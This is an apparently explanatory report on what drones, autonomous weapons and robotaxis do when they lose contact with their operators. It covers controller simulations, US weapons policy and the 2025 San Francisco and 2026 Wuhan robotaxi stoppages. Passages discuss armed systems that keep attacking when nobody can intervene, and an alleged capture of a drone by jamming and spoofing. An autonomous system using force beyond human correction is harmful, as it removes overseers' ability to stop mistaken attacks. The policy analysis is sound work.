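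The easiest lost link to handle was an arriving aircraft that continued to its planned landing. Some controllers handling departures did not regard this as a lost link. They rated their success in resolving it at about 3 out of 10, apparently because they had had nothing to resolve. Leaving controllers nothing to resolve is about the best result a fallback could have, so it would be a mistake to count the low rating against the procedure.

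Landing against the flow of traffic was much worse. In these scenarios, the wind shifted after the aircraft lost its link, and the airport reversed its landing direction. The aircraft kept to its stored arrival and approached in the opposite direction to everyone else. Controllers apparently held departures on the ground to make room, and an average of 20 aircraft took off per run instead of about 27. The controllers ranked this the hardest situation, harder than two lost links at once. The stored plan was sensible when the operator filed it but had since gone out of date. Letting the aircraft choose a runway based on the wind it measures might help, provided that controllers know the rule it uses.

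The evidence was less clear on whether an aircraft that loses its link after take-off should circle once before returning. Runs without the circle had eight losses of separation and runs with it had five, where a loss of separation means that two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. But controllers ranked the version with the circle as slightly harder. The numbers are too small to show which version is better, and most of the losses of separation did not involve the lost-link aircraft.

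All ten controllers said charts were a workable way to communicate lost-link procedures. Thompson and colleagues recommend letting each airport choose its own procedure, as long as it uses the same one for every operator. This seems a good compromise because the best route depends on local terrain and traffic, and controllers at each airport would need to learn only one set of rules.

### How much warning controllers need

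The other simulation dealt with aircraft cruising at high altitude. For the companion *En Route* report of the same title, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) again recruited ten controllers, nearly all of whom had worked with uncrewed aircraft before. Each managed a busy piece of airspace without the assistant many would normally have.

The researchers varied two delays and the way the controller received the aircraft's lost-link route. The controller received the route 1 or 4 minutes after code 7400 appeared, and the aircraft made its first turn 2 or 4 minutes after that. The pilot read the route out by radio, a researcher handed over a printed copy, or the route appeared on the controller's screen ready to accept. These combinations made twelve scenarios. In a thirteenth, the aircraft stayed on its planned route, and in a fourteenth, no link failed.

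The method of delivery made the biggest difference. Controllers have to enter the new route into their system, partly so that neighbouring sectors can see it in advance, and they often needed several attempts to enter it.

| How the route arrived | Average time until the final entry | Effectiveness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot by radio | 228 seconds | 5.0 |
| Printed copy | 110 seconds | 5.6 |
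| On screen, ready to accept | 63 seconds | 8.8 |

A two-minute warning was therefore often too short when the pilot read out the route, and many aircraft turned before the controller had finished. Controllers did better when they had lost voice contact with the pilot, because in those scenarios the route came on paper or on screen. Reading a seven-part route aloud and having the controller repeat it took up a busy radio channel and made mistakes more likely. With automation, one controller never accepted the new route because he did not notice the small "T" that marked it, so the researchers recommend a sound or a blinking light.

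Thompson and colleagues advise giving controllers the lost-link information within 2 minutes, and keeping the aircraft from turning for at least 4 minutes after controllers receive the route, especially if they have no automated help. The simulation supports these figures only loosely. It tested delivery delays of 1 and 4 minutes, but not 2. Controllers clearly preferred the shorter delay but could work with the longer one. They said they wanted more time before the turn, yet rated overall safety slightly lower with 4 minutes than with 2. The time they took to enter the routes is stronger evidence for a long warning. Nearly all finished within 7 minutes, but the slowest took more than 10. The whole study had only three losses of separation, none involving the lost-link aircraft, and no scenario had more than one lost link. Heavier traffic or a failure affecting several aircraft could well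 require more time.

The two delays add up to about six minutes of flying straight ahead. The faster of the simulated aircraft cruised at 330 knots and would cover 33 nautical miles (61 kilometres) in that time. This is usually harmless at high altitude, but if the small drone with 14 minutes of battery followed the same rule, it could use up the charge it needs to fly home.

The researchers also chose to trigger the first turn at a named point on the route rather than after a countdown, because a controller can enter a known point immediately, whereas the aircraft's position when a countdown ends is uncertain. The drawback is that an aircraft may lose its link just before it reaches the point. The researchers avoided this in the simulation by timing the failures so that none occurred just before the point. A real procedure could have the aircraft skip any point less than six minutes ahead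 and turn at the next one.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, proposed a separate volume of standards for the C2 link in 2019. ICAO's *Annex 10 Volume V and VI on RPAS C2 Link* (2020) describes the plan, which included a section on contingency and emergency procedures. The first part of the standards would apply to any radio technology, and more detailed standards for particular technologies would follow. ICAO saw no need for different operators' links to work with one another, since each connects only one operator's aircraft and ground station. That reasoning does not extend to lost-link behaviour, because different operators' aircraft share airspace. The target date for the standards to apply was 28 November 2024, if related amendments were ready by then, but the proposal alone does not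 establish what binds countries now.

In the United States, the FAA is close to its deadline for Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. A lost link leaves the pilot with the least information on these flights, because the pilot cannot see where the drone is going. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from then to issue the final rule. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline, and had been since July.

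Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to these drones, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January. A later report by Congress's audit office found gaps in the agency's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Giving way is already hard when the drone is small and its pilot is far away. If the drone has also lost its link, nobody can tell it to move, and the pilot of the other aircraft has to rely on it to fly as expected.

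## What may a military drone do without its operator?

A civil drone's lost-link route is safest when everyone nearby knows it in advance. A military drone also has to stay clear of other aircraft, but an enemy may have cut its link and may also know its route.

If a drone always returns home when it loses contact, an enemy can end its mission by jamming the link. The return flight may also reveal where it was launched. A drone that circles while it tries to reconnect is an easy target, and one that lands may give the enemy its cameras, software and any weapon on board. Continuing the mission avoids these problems, but nobody can call off the armed drone while it is out of contact.

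Commanders can reduce the problem by changing the return route often, or by choosing a recovery point well away from the base. Their own air defence crews still need to know the current plan, because an unannounced drone flying towards them looks much like an attack. Sharing the plan with those crews while keeping it from the enemy is harder when several allied forces use the same airspace.

All of this concerns where the drone flies. The main US policy on autonomous weapons deals almost entirely with a separate question, whether the drone may fire.

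### Three drones that lost contact

In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It flew towards Washington and entered the capital's restricted airspace before its operators regained control and landed it. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the helicopter from following its stored lost-link procedure. A fallback procedure is also software, and it may get very little use before an emergency.

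A more serious case occurred in September 2009, when the crew of a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the Air Force, the Reaper was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed US fighter shot it down over remote mountains in the north. This worked because a fighter was available and the ground below was nearly empty. It would be a poor plan over a city or for twenty drones at once.

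The facts of the third case are disputed, and no public evidence has settled them. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, that looked largely intact. The NATO command in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over the west of the country. Iranian officials said their forces had brought it down electronically, and an Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that they had cut its link and then fed it false position signals so that it would land in Iran. American officials rejected that account and blamed a malfunction. If the engineer was right, Iran captured the drone by exploiting its procedure for returning after it lost its link.

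### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on when a weapon may choose its own targets in Directive 3000.09. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

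Under the 2012 text, if communications are degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack any target that an authorised human operator has not already selected.

Suppose an operator selects a particular radar truck at 10:00, the link fails at 10:02 and the drone reaches the truck at 10:10. The rule lets the drone attack. The drone may also steer itself to the truck and time the shot, because the directive counts both as semi-autonomous functions as long as a human chose the target. If the truck has left and an identical one is parked nearby, the drone is not allowed to attack the second truck. It may film that truck and report it later, because the rule covers only selecting and attacking together.

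The rule does not require the drone to abort, go home or ask again, or limit how long the operator's choice remains valid. A different paragraph partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete an attack in a time consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or seek further input from an operator. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it must end the attack, but only once the intended time has run out.

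The rule always allowed exceptions. Under the directive's approval paragraph, a semi-autonomous weapon outside the ordinary categories can go ahead if three senior officials approve it before formal development and again before fielding. A drone designed to pick new targets when jammed would have needed those approvals.

### How the directive treats autonomous weapons

The lost-communications rule does not mention autonomous weapons, and it would make little sense for them because they can pick their own targets without a link. The Department controls these weapons mainly through testing and senior approval, long before launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to many news reports. The main reason it gives for wanting them is that they could operate where communications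 are degraded or denied.

Some autonomous weapons can skip the senior review. The best known are defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot. An operator has to supervise these systems and be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, extends this exemption to networked defences in which the weapon is not at the base it protects. If the supervisor's only connection to such a weapon fails, the weapon can keep firing and nobody can stop it. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so on a literal reading the operator must be able to intervene even when the link is lost. The obvious ways to comply are to have the weapon hold fire when it loses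 contact or to keep a second means of stopping it, but the directive does not explicitly require either.

It is also hard to tell how strict the approval process is in practice. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now report to Congress every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress of any waiver.

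### What changed in 2023

The sentence on lost communications is not in the 2023 text. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, described the new version as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch did not mention the missing sentence in its detailed comparison of the two versions.

| Matter | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon picks a new target when cut off | Forbidden by a specific design rule, unless senior officials approve | No specific rule; a weapon intended to do this needs senior approval as partly autonomous |
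| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but never a whole type of tank |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed bases and platforms; no human targets | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment only |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

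The two versions have much the same effect on a weapon designed to choose targets when jammed. The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires senior approval for a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. A drone clearly has both if it attacks only what its operator selects while the link works, but picks its own targets when the link fails.

The difference lies in the word "intended". The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone whose software picks a new target because of a bug could still be exempt, since nobody intended it to do that. The 2012 rule was about how the weapon behaves, so an engineer could check it by cutting the link on a test range and watching what happened. The 2023 text still requires realistic testing against an enemy's likely countermeasures, so a careful tester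 would probably run the same trial, but a careless one might skip it because the text no longer explicitly requires it.

Other changes made the policy stricter. Under the new definition of a target group, a commander can no longer treat "any tank of this model" as a selection. With such an order, a drone that lost its link could hunt for hours and still count as semi-autonomous. The limit on area also helps, because a weapon could otherwise finish its attack on time but in the wrong place.

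Human Rights Watch objects to several deletions of the word "control". The 2012 text required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the corresponding passage now refers only to failures. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The 2023 version still requires protection against unauthorised interference, so a hijacked link remains covered. On balance, the Department should restore the lost-communications sentence, because doing so would have almost no drawback.

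### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. As of early December, no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

Two of the memorandum's aims conflict when a link fails. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for safeguards to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or degrading an AI system that troops depend on. A drone steered by a remote model over a link that an enemy can jam would struggle to meet the second aim. Moving the model on board solves that problem, but the drone can then keep operating while the link is down and nobody can correct it. The new directive will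 have to specify which aim takes priority during an attack, or at least how long a weapon may operate without correction.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These requirements are clear enough while the link works. But jamming makes remote manual control impossible, and "fail-safe" could mean either that the weapon stops or that it has a backup radio. The House committee's shorter version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its directive. The Arms Control Association considered final passage of the Senate rules uncertain.

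Experts disagree about which definitions need fixing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing ones, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Lost links add to this confusion, because a weapon labelled as supervised at launch is unsupervised during an outage. A definition that covered each weapon's behaviour both with and without contact would be more useful than a single label.

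### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made this much more pressing. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides on the attack. Most drones depend on a continuous link to these people. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them fall or drift off course.

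Both armies therefore have a strong reason to put more on board, and the Starshield restrictions of October 2026 gave Ukraine another.

The decisions that move on board differ a lot in how much they matter for the use of force. A drone that navigates by itself does a pilot's job but doesn't decide whom to attack. Under the US definitions, a drone would still count as semi-autonomous if it followed a truck its pilot had already marked, but not if it searched an area and picked a truck for itself. Jamming pushes designers to move more decisions on board, but the most important one, the choice of target, can stay with the pilot if the pilot can mark the target before the link fails.

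How far either side has gone is less clear. Bondar and Mande describe navigation aids and automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. They write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles everything on its own, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later in the same paper they state that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The more cautious statement seems safer to rely on, because there they describe what such a drone would have to do: plan its route, navigate without satellites, identify a target and choose how to strike it.

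CSIS also discusses autonomy in the software that coordinates many drones. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield. Bondar and Mande expect such software to eventually select targets and assign weapons to them, and they want the US definition of an autonomous weapon to include this software.

They have a good point, and lost links make it stronger. Suppose software picks a target and sends it to a drone, and the link then fails. No person chose the target, but the drone may look like an ordinary semi-autonomous weapon carrying out an earlier order, because it did not choose the target either. The 2023 directive defines an operator as a person, so a target that only software has selected should not count as selected. A drone would need to receive a record of who approved the target along with the target, and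 check that record before attacking out of contact.

### Is a decision made before the link failed enough?

Behind these rules is a disagreement about whether a weapon may use force when nobody can stop it.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It reports that more than 70 countries support a treaty with some combination of prohibitions and restrictions. It prefers the word "control" to "judgment" because control covers both the mental decision and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It does not set out a rule for lost links, but its reasoning supports a strict one, because an operator who has lost contact can still judge an attack to be wrong but can't prevent it.

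The Congressional Research Service explains that under US policy, by contrast, "human judgment over the use of force" means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. If a commander made those decisions properly before launch, the weapon can carry them out without further contact.

People who hold this view can point out that armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back once fired, such as artillery shells, which have no communications link. The 2012 and 2023 directives both treat a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if the operator follows procedures that make the chosen target very likely to be the only one its seeker can find. They can argue that it would be odd to ban a drone for doing the same thing.

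The reply is that a missile arrives soon after the decision, while a drone may take much longer. Suppose that civilians pass a certain target at random, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that at least one has arrived t minutes after the operator last looked is

P = 1 − e^(−t/20)

The chance is about 2.5% for a missile that takes 30 seconds, 39% for a drone that arrives after ten minutes, and 95% for one that arrives after an hour. Some of the civilians will have moved on by then, and the drone's own sensors may notice those who have not. But no on-board sensor can detect that a ceasefire began five minutes ago, or that the commander has changed his mind. The comparison with missiles therefore justifies short attacks out of contact much better than long ones.

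Supporters of acting on prior decisions also argue that if a drone had to stop using force whenever it lost contact, an enemy could protect an ammunition depot, or a missile launcher about to fire on a city, by jamming the link. This is a serious drawback, and opponents of autonomous weapons should admit it. They can answer that an enemy who learns how a drone recognises targets can try to deceive it, and that an operator who sees a mistake coming can't stop a drone that is out of contact.

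The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may well be true on average, but better accuracy doesn't help when the original decision to attack has become wrong, for instance because a soldier has surrendered. It also doesn't settle who is responsible for an attack that the commander would have called off.

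A drone that loses contact can stop attacking and keep flying. It could make its weapon safe, leave the area and land somewhere the commander chose in advance. Stopping is dangerous mostly when the fallback is badly designed. For example, an armed drone that drops out of the sky when it loses contact may land on a village.

The most reasonable position is probably between the two. When contact fails, the drone should not add to its list of permitted targets, as the 2012 rule required, and its permission to attack each one should expire after a time that depends on how quickly conditions there are likely to change. That time might be fairly long for a warship at sea and very short for a truck in a town. If the target is a person, losing contact should generally end the attack, because people can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and software may not recognise either.

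One objection is that an opponent may accept no such limits. CSIS warns that indefinite caution puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia learns from every attack while the United States deliberates. But it proposes that the US military experiment with autonomy in its own training and exercises. Commanders can learn there how a drone behaves under jamming, without first giving up the requirement that a person chooses what it attacks.

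## What happens when robotaxis cannot reach their remote staff?

A robotaxi that cannot reach its remote staff can still drive but may lack permission for its next move, so it may have to stop and wait. Similarly, an armed drone that loses contact may have to hold fire on a target it could still hit. But the robotaxi is often in a traffic lane when it stops. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped like this so often that the company suspended its service. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan.

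### How a robotaxi asks for help

Robotaxi companies use remote staff to very different degrees, and the industry calls all of it teleoperation, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. Waymo's version is remote assistance, in which agents answer questions from the driving software. At a traffic light that has lost power, it works roughly like this:

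1. The car recognises that the light is dead and treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.
2. If the software is confident, the car crosses without asking anyone.
3. If it is not, the car asks an agent to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate.
4. The car waits where it is until an agent answers.
5. Once the agent has confirmed, the car drives itself across.

If a cyclist rides out just after the remote agent has confirmed, the car has to detect her and stop. With remote driving, the remote driver would have to see her on a screen and brake over the link.

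The California DMV sets stricter conditions for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs a special permit and a fairly clean driving record, and the company has to explain how it will prevent fatigue. An assistant needs an ordinary driving licence and training for each type of request. The difference makes sense because the car's own software can still catch some of an assistant's mistakes.

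A car stopped at a junction can wait five seconds for an answer from remote staff, though the same delay would make remote driving impossible. Because the cars can wait, a small team can serve a large fleet. This also makes a staff shortage easy to overlook, since every waiting car is behaving as designed.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E. It affected nearly a third of the city and at one point 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. That figure comes from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The city's transport agency answered two weeks later with SFMTA's *Reply Comments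 of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the two documents give this sequence:

- Noon: The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars cross the dark junctions without notable trouble.
- 2:20 pm: Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road for other crews.
- About 3 pm: Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers start calling the company's hotline.
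- About 5 pm: Requests for confirmation climb well above their usual volume, and the answers slow down.
- 5:14 pm: Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late.
- 5:43 pm: Dispatchers call about a Waymo car that is blocking Grant Avenue near a burning building. Ten minutes later they are still on hold.
- 5:55 pm: Waymo suspends its service.
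- 6 to 8 pm: The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

The surge in requests cannot explain all of this, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly, probably because cars already waiting for an answer still needed one.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, or nearly two per car in the area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to fetch the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

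The number of stops is only a rough guide to the harm. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving caused some of them, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without an expert review of each case. The total also excludes stops shorter than two minutes, so a car that blocked a junction for 110 seconds is not counted.

The city's records are also incomplete, because its staff had more urgent work than paperwork. They show 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city found at least four such incidents.

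Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline had also done badly six months earlier, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

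### Was the network down, or were the staff busy?

A bystander can't tell whether a stopped robotaxi has no mobile coverage or its remote assistants are all busy. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations soon after the blackout. The power cut might have taken down wireless communications, leaving assistants unable to reach the cars. The assistants might have got through but made only suggestions that the cars' software rejected. Or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests so badly that delays grew longer than a staff shortage alone would cause.

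Waymo attributes the stops to overload. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the blackout, the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The later filing gives the same cause and does not mention lost coverage. The high share of cars that eventually drove on is also consistent with overload, since a car with a dead connection could not have received its confirmation. Some cars may still have lost coverage for a while, but outsiders cannot check because the detailed records of the stops are confidential.

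The numbers are slightly puzzling, though. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, the total would be 58 hours of work, which 70 people could finish in 50 minutes.

Presumably many of the 70 were off shift or helping cars in other cities, and most of the requests came within a short time. Some requests probably took much longer than 30 seconds, and cars stuck in gridlock may have sent requests about many things besides traffic lights. Smith's suggestion about the queue could also be part of the answer. If assistants always take the oldest request first, they may help a car in a quiet side street while another blocks an ambulance. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had since set up a kind of triage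 for operational problems, which suggests that the order in which assistants handled requests had been a weakness.

The car should respond differently when the network is down than when the staff are busy. Without a network, asking again achieves nothing, so the car has to rely on what it has on board. When the staff are busy, the car can still receive an estimate of the wait over the working link. If the wait is 15 minutes, it can pull over before it reaches the junction.

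### How quickly 20 assistants fall behind

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 assistants on shift, and each request takes 30 seconds. One assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 2,400. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour. Those 1,000 requests keep about 8 assistants busy, so a manager could easily conclude that the company has twice the staff it needs.

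During a blackout, each car might send ten requests an hour, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would send 10,000. If the remote team answers 2,400 an hour, the backlog would grow by 7,600 requests every hour.

It cannot keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for one answer does not ask for another. The number of cars still driving settles at

D = C/r

where C is the number of requests the team can answer in an hour and r is the number that each driving car makes in an hour. With C = 2,400 and r = 10, only 240 cars are driving. The other 760 are standing, and each waits about 19 minutes for its answer, drives for six and then stops again. It takes only a quarter of an hour for about 700 cars to come to a standstill.

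| Requests per driving car per hour | Assistants | Time per request | Cars standing | Time until answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 s | about 8 | 30 s |
| 5 | 20 | 30 s | 520 | 13 min |
| 10 | 20 | 30 s | 760 | 19 min |
| 10 | 40 | 30 s | 520 | 6.5 min |
| 10 | 20 | 60 s | 880 | 44 min |

Even with twice the staff, more than half the fleet is stopped. The company would need roughly 80 assistants to keep up, and on most days about 70 of them would have nothing to do. The last row is perhaps the most realistic for a blackout, because a junction where a police officer is waving cars through takes longer to judge than an ordinary one. Requests are therefore likely to take longer to answer just as they become more frequent.

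A company therefore needs to notice the surge within minutes. In this example, the trouble starts when each car sends more than about 2.4 requests an hour, and an alarm set at twice the normal rate would sound before that. In San Francisco, the service was suspended 55 minutes after the surge began.

### What Waymo changed, and what its critics wanted

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alarm that responds to a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Reducing requests is better than hiring more remote staff because it takes effect immediately and does not leave dozens of people idle for the rest of the year.

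But it also removes a safety check. Waymo introduced the confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". If assistants had been preventing one bad crossing in every 2,000, dropping the check for 7,000 crossings would let three or four bad ones through. If they hardly ever prevented one, the check mostly caused delay. Waymo should be able to tell from its records which is closer to the truth, and it would help if the company published the answer.

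The new system also depends on the link. If an earthquake brought down phone masts as well as power lines, a car might receive neither the blackout warning nor an assistant's answer. The car could partly make up for this by inferring a blackout from what it has seen, which requires no network. Three dead traffic lights in a row would be good evidence.

Waymo's managers accepted much of the blame at the March hearing. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said of the hotline, "Absolutely we did not perform well" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). He explained that the company had not paused the service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. A colleague said PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons to wait, but a company deciding when to suspend its service should probably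 give more weight to the length of its own queue than to somebody else's forecast.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he called the episode "entirely foreseeable", while Waymo, in its filing, called it a novel challenge. Koopman's view is more convincing, because California often loses power, as another expert told Axios, and Waymo wrote in its own blog post that the confirmation system had handled smaller outages. The company knew that outages led to requests, and could have worked out the effect of a larger one.

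However, Koopman's description somewhat understates the software's role. The cars' designers made them wait at the junction for an answer and set no time limit after which they would clear the way by themselves. Under the levels of automation defined by SAE, the standards body, a level 4 car has to handle its own fallback, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 may be the right label for a car that just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. The label matters because California allows driverless testing only for cars at level 4 or 5.

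### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage must have been more frightening for the people in the cars, because some of the Apollo Go cars stopped on elevated roads and riders waited for up to two hours. Waymo advises riders in a stopped car to stay seated with their belts fastened, but lets them get out if they think it best. Riders can hardly do that safely on an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides and no pavement.

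The stops do not in themselves reveal the cause. Several kinds of failure could halt 100 cars at once, and each would leave different traces:

- If the assistants were overloaded, the stops would build up over time, and many cars would drive on as their answers came through, as they did in San Francisco.
- If a mobile network failed, phones on the same network and in the same streets would lose service too.
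- If Baidu's servers crashed or a faulty software update went out, Apollo Go cars would stop at nearly the same time in many places while the phones around them kept working.

Without the logs from the cars and servers, all of these explanations are conjecture. It matters which one is correct, because extra assistants would not have helped after a server crash, and a second mobile network would not have helped with a faulty update.

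The authorities later froze permits. A freeze keeps the problem from growing, but the cars already on the road still have the same fallback. California instead tightened its rules and kept processing Waymo's filings. In August, CPUC (2026) approved one that the company had first submitted five weeks after the blackout.

### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for a fleet

Engineers who test one car at a time may reasonably conclude that stopping is safe, but that conclusion assumes that cars fail independently.

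Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends one hour in every 1,000 stuck on the road. If the cars get stuck independently, an average of one is stuck at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in nine million. Suppose instead that all the cars depend on one server, which fails for one hour in every 1,000. The average is still one stuck car, but none are stuck for weeks and then all 1,000 are stuck in the same hour. A safety report that gives only the average would make the two fleets look the same.

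The harm from stopped robotaxis grows faster than the number of cars. Two stopped in adjacent lanes can close a road that either alone would have left open. In San Francisco, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Smith notes that freeing them may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car's request separately, because a remote assistant may tell a car to go when the car in front cannot move until a third one does.

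Recovery crews have to drive through the same jam. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, 100 cars take five hours. Some cars may have flat batteries by the time a crew arrives, because a waiting car still powers its computers, sensors and heating. A car that draws 3 kilowatts and has 15 kilowatt-hours left will run out in five hours. It will then need a tow truck, even if a remote assistant can reach it again.

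An event that stops many cars is also likely to make clear streets more important than usual. San Francisco's fire department received 58% more calls than average in the 24 hours from that Saturday morning. The city argued in its comments to the CPUC that emergency planning requirements should become stricter as fleets grow. That seems right, because 50 stopped cars are mainly a problem for their owner, but 5,000 could block the routes that people need to leave a burning district.

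Designers can reduce the danger without making any single car more reliable. A car can wait for remote staff to answer before it enters the junction, or in a nearby parking bay. The company can assign cars to different waiting places so that they do not all head for the same car park. Drone operators can similarly give their aircraft different return heights. The company can also divide the fleet between two networks and install software updates on a few cars at a time, so that one fault stops only some of them.

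### California's 2026 rules

California's DMV finalised new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. Until then, it had learned of cars stuck on the road only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must meet the conditions in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* to run a driverless service. Several of these conditions deal with communications, which raises the question of how much each would have helped on 20 December.

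| What the company must do | Likely effect on 20 December |
|---|---|
| Monitor the cars and the link continuously, using a redundant communications network | Small, if the link was mostly working |
| Describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades | Small, because the staff were overloaded |
| Answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, by telephone and through a voice device at the car | Large: 31 calls would have meant at most 16 minutes of waiting |
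| Tell its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official message | Fewer cars near the fires, but no help with a car already stuck |
| Report immobilisations every month | At most a few dozen of the 1,593 stops |

The rule on lost links requires companies to describe how the car will respond, but it does not prescribe a response. This lets companies choose a good response for each type of car and road, but it relies heavily on the officials who read the descriptions to notice problems, such as a plan to stop every car wherever it is when the network fails.

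The 30-second rule has applied since 1 July 2026. The people who answer must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs. The rule sets no deadline for getting the car out of the way, so a company could answer in 20 seconds and still leave an ambulance waiting for half an hour.

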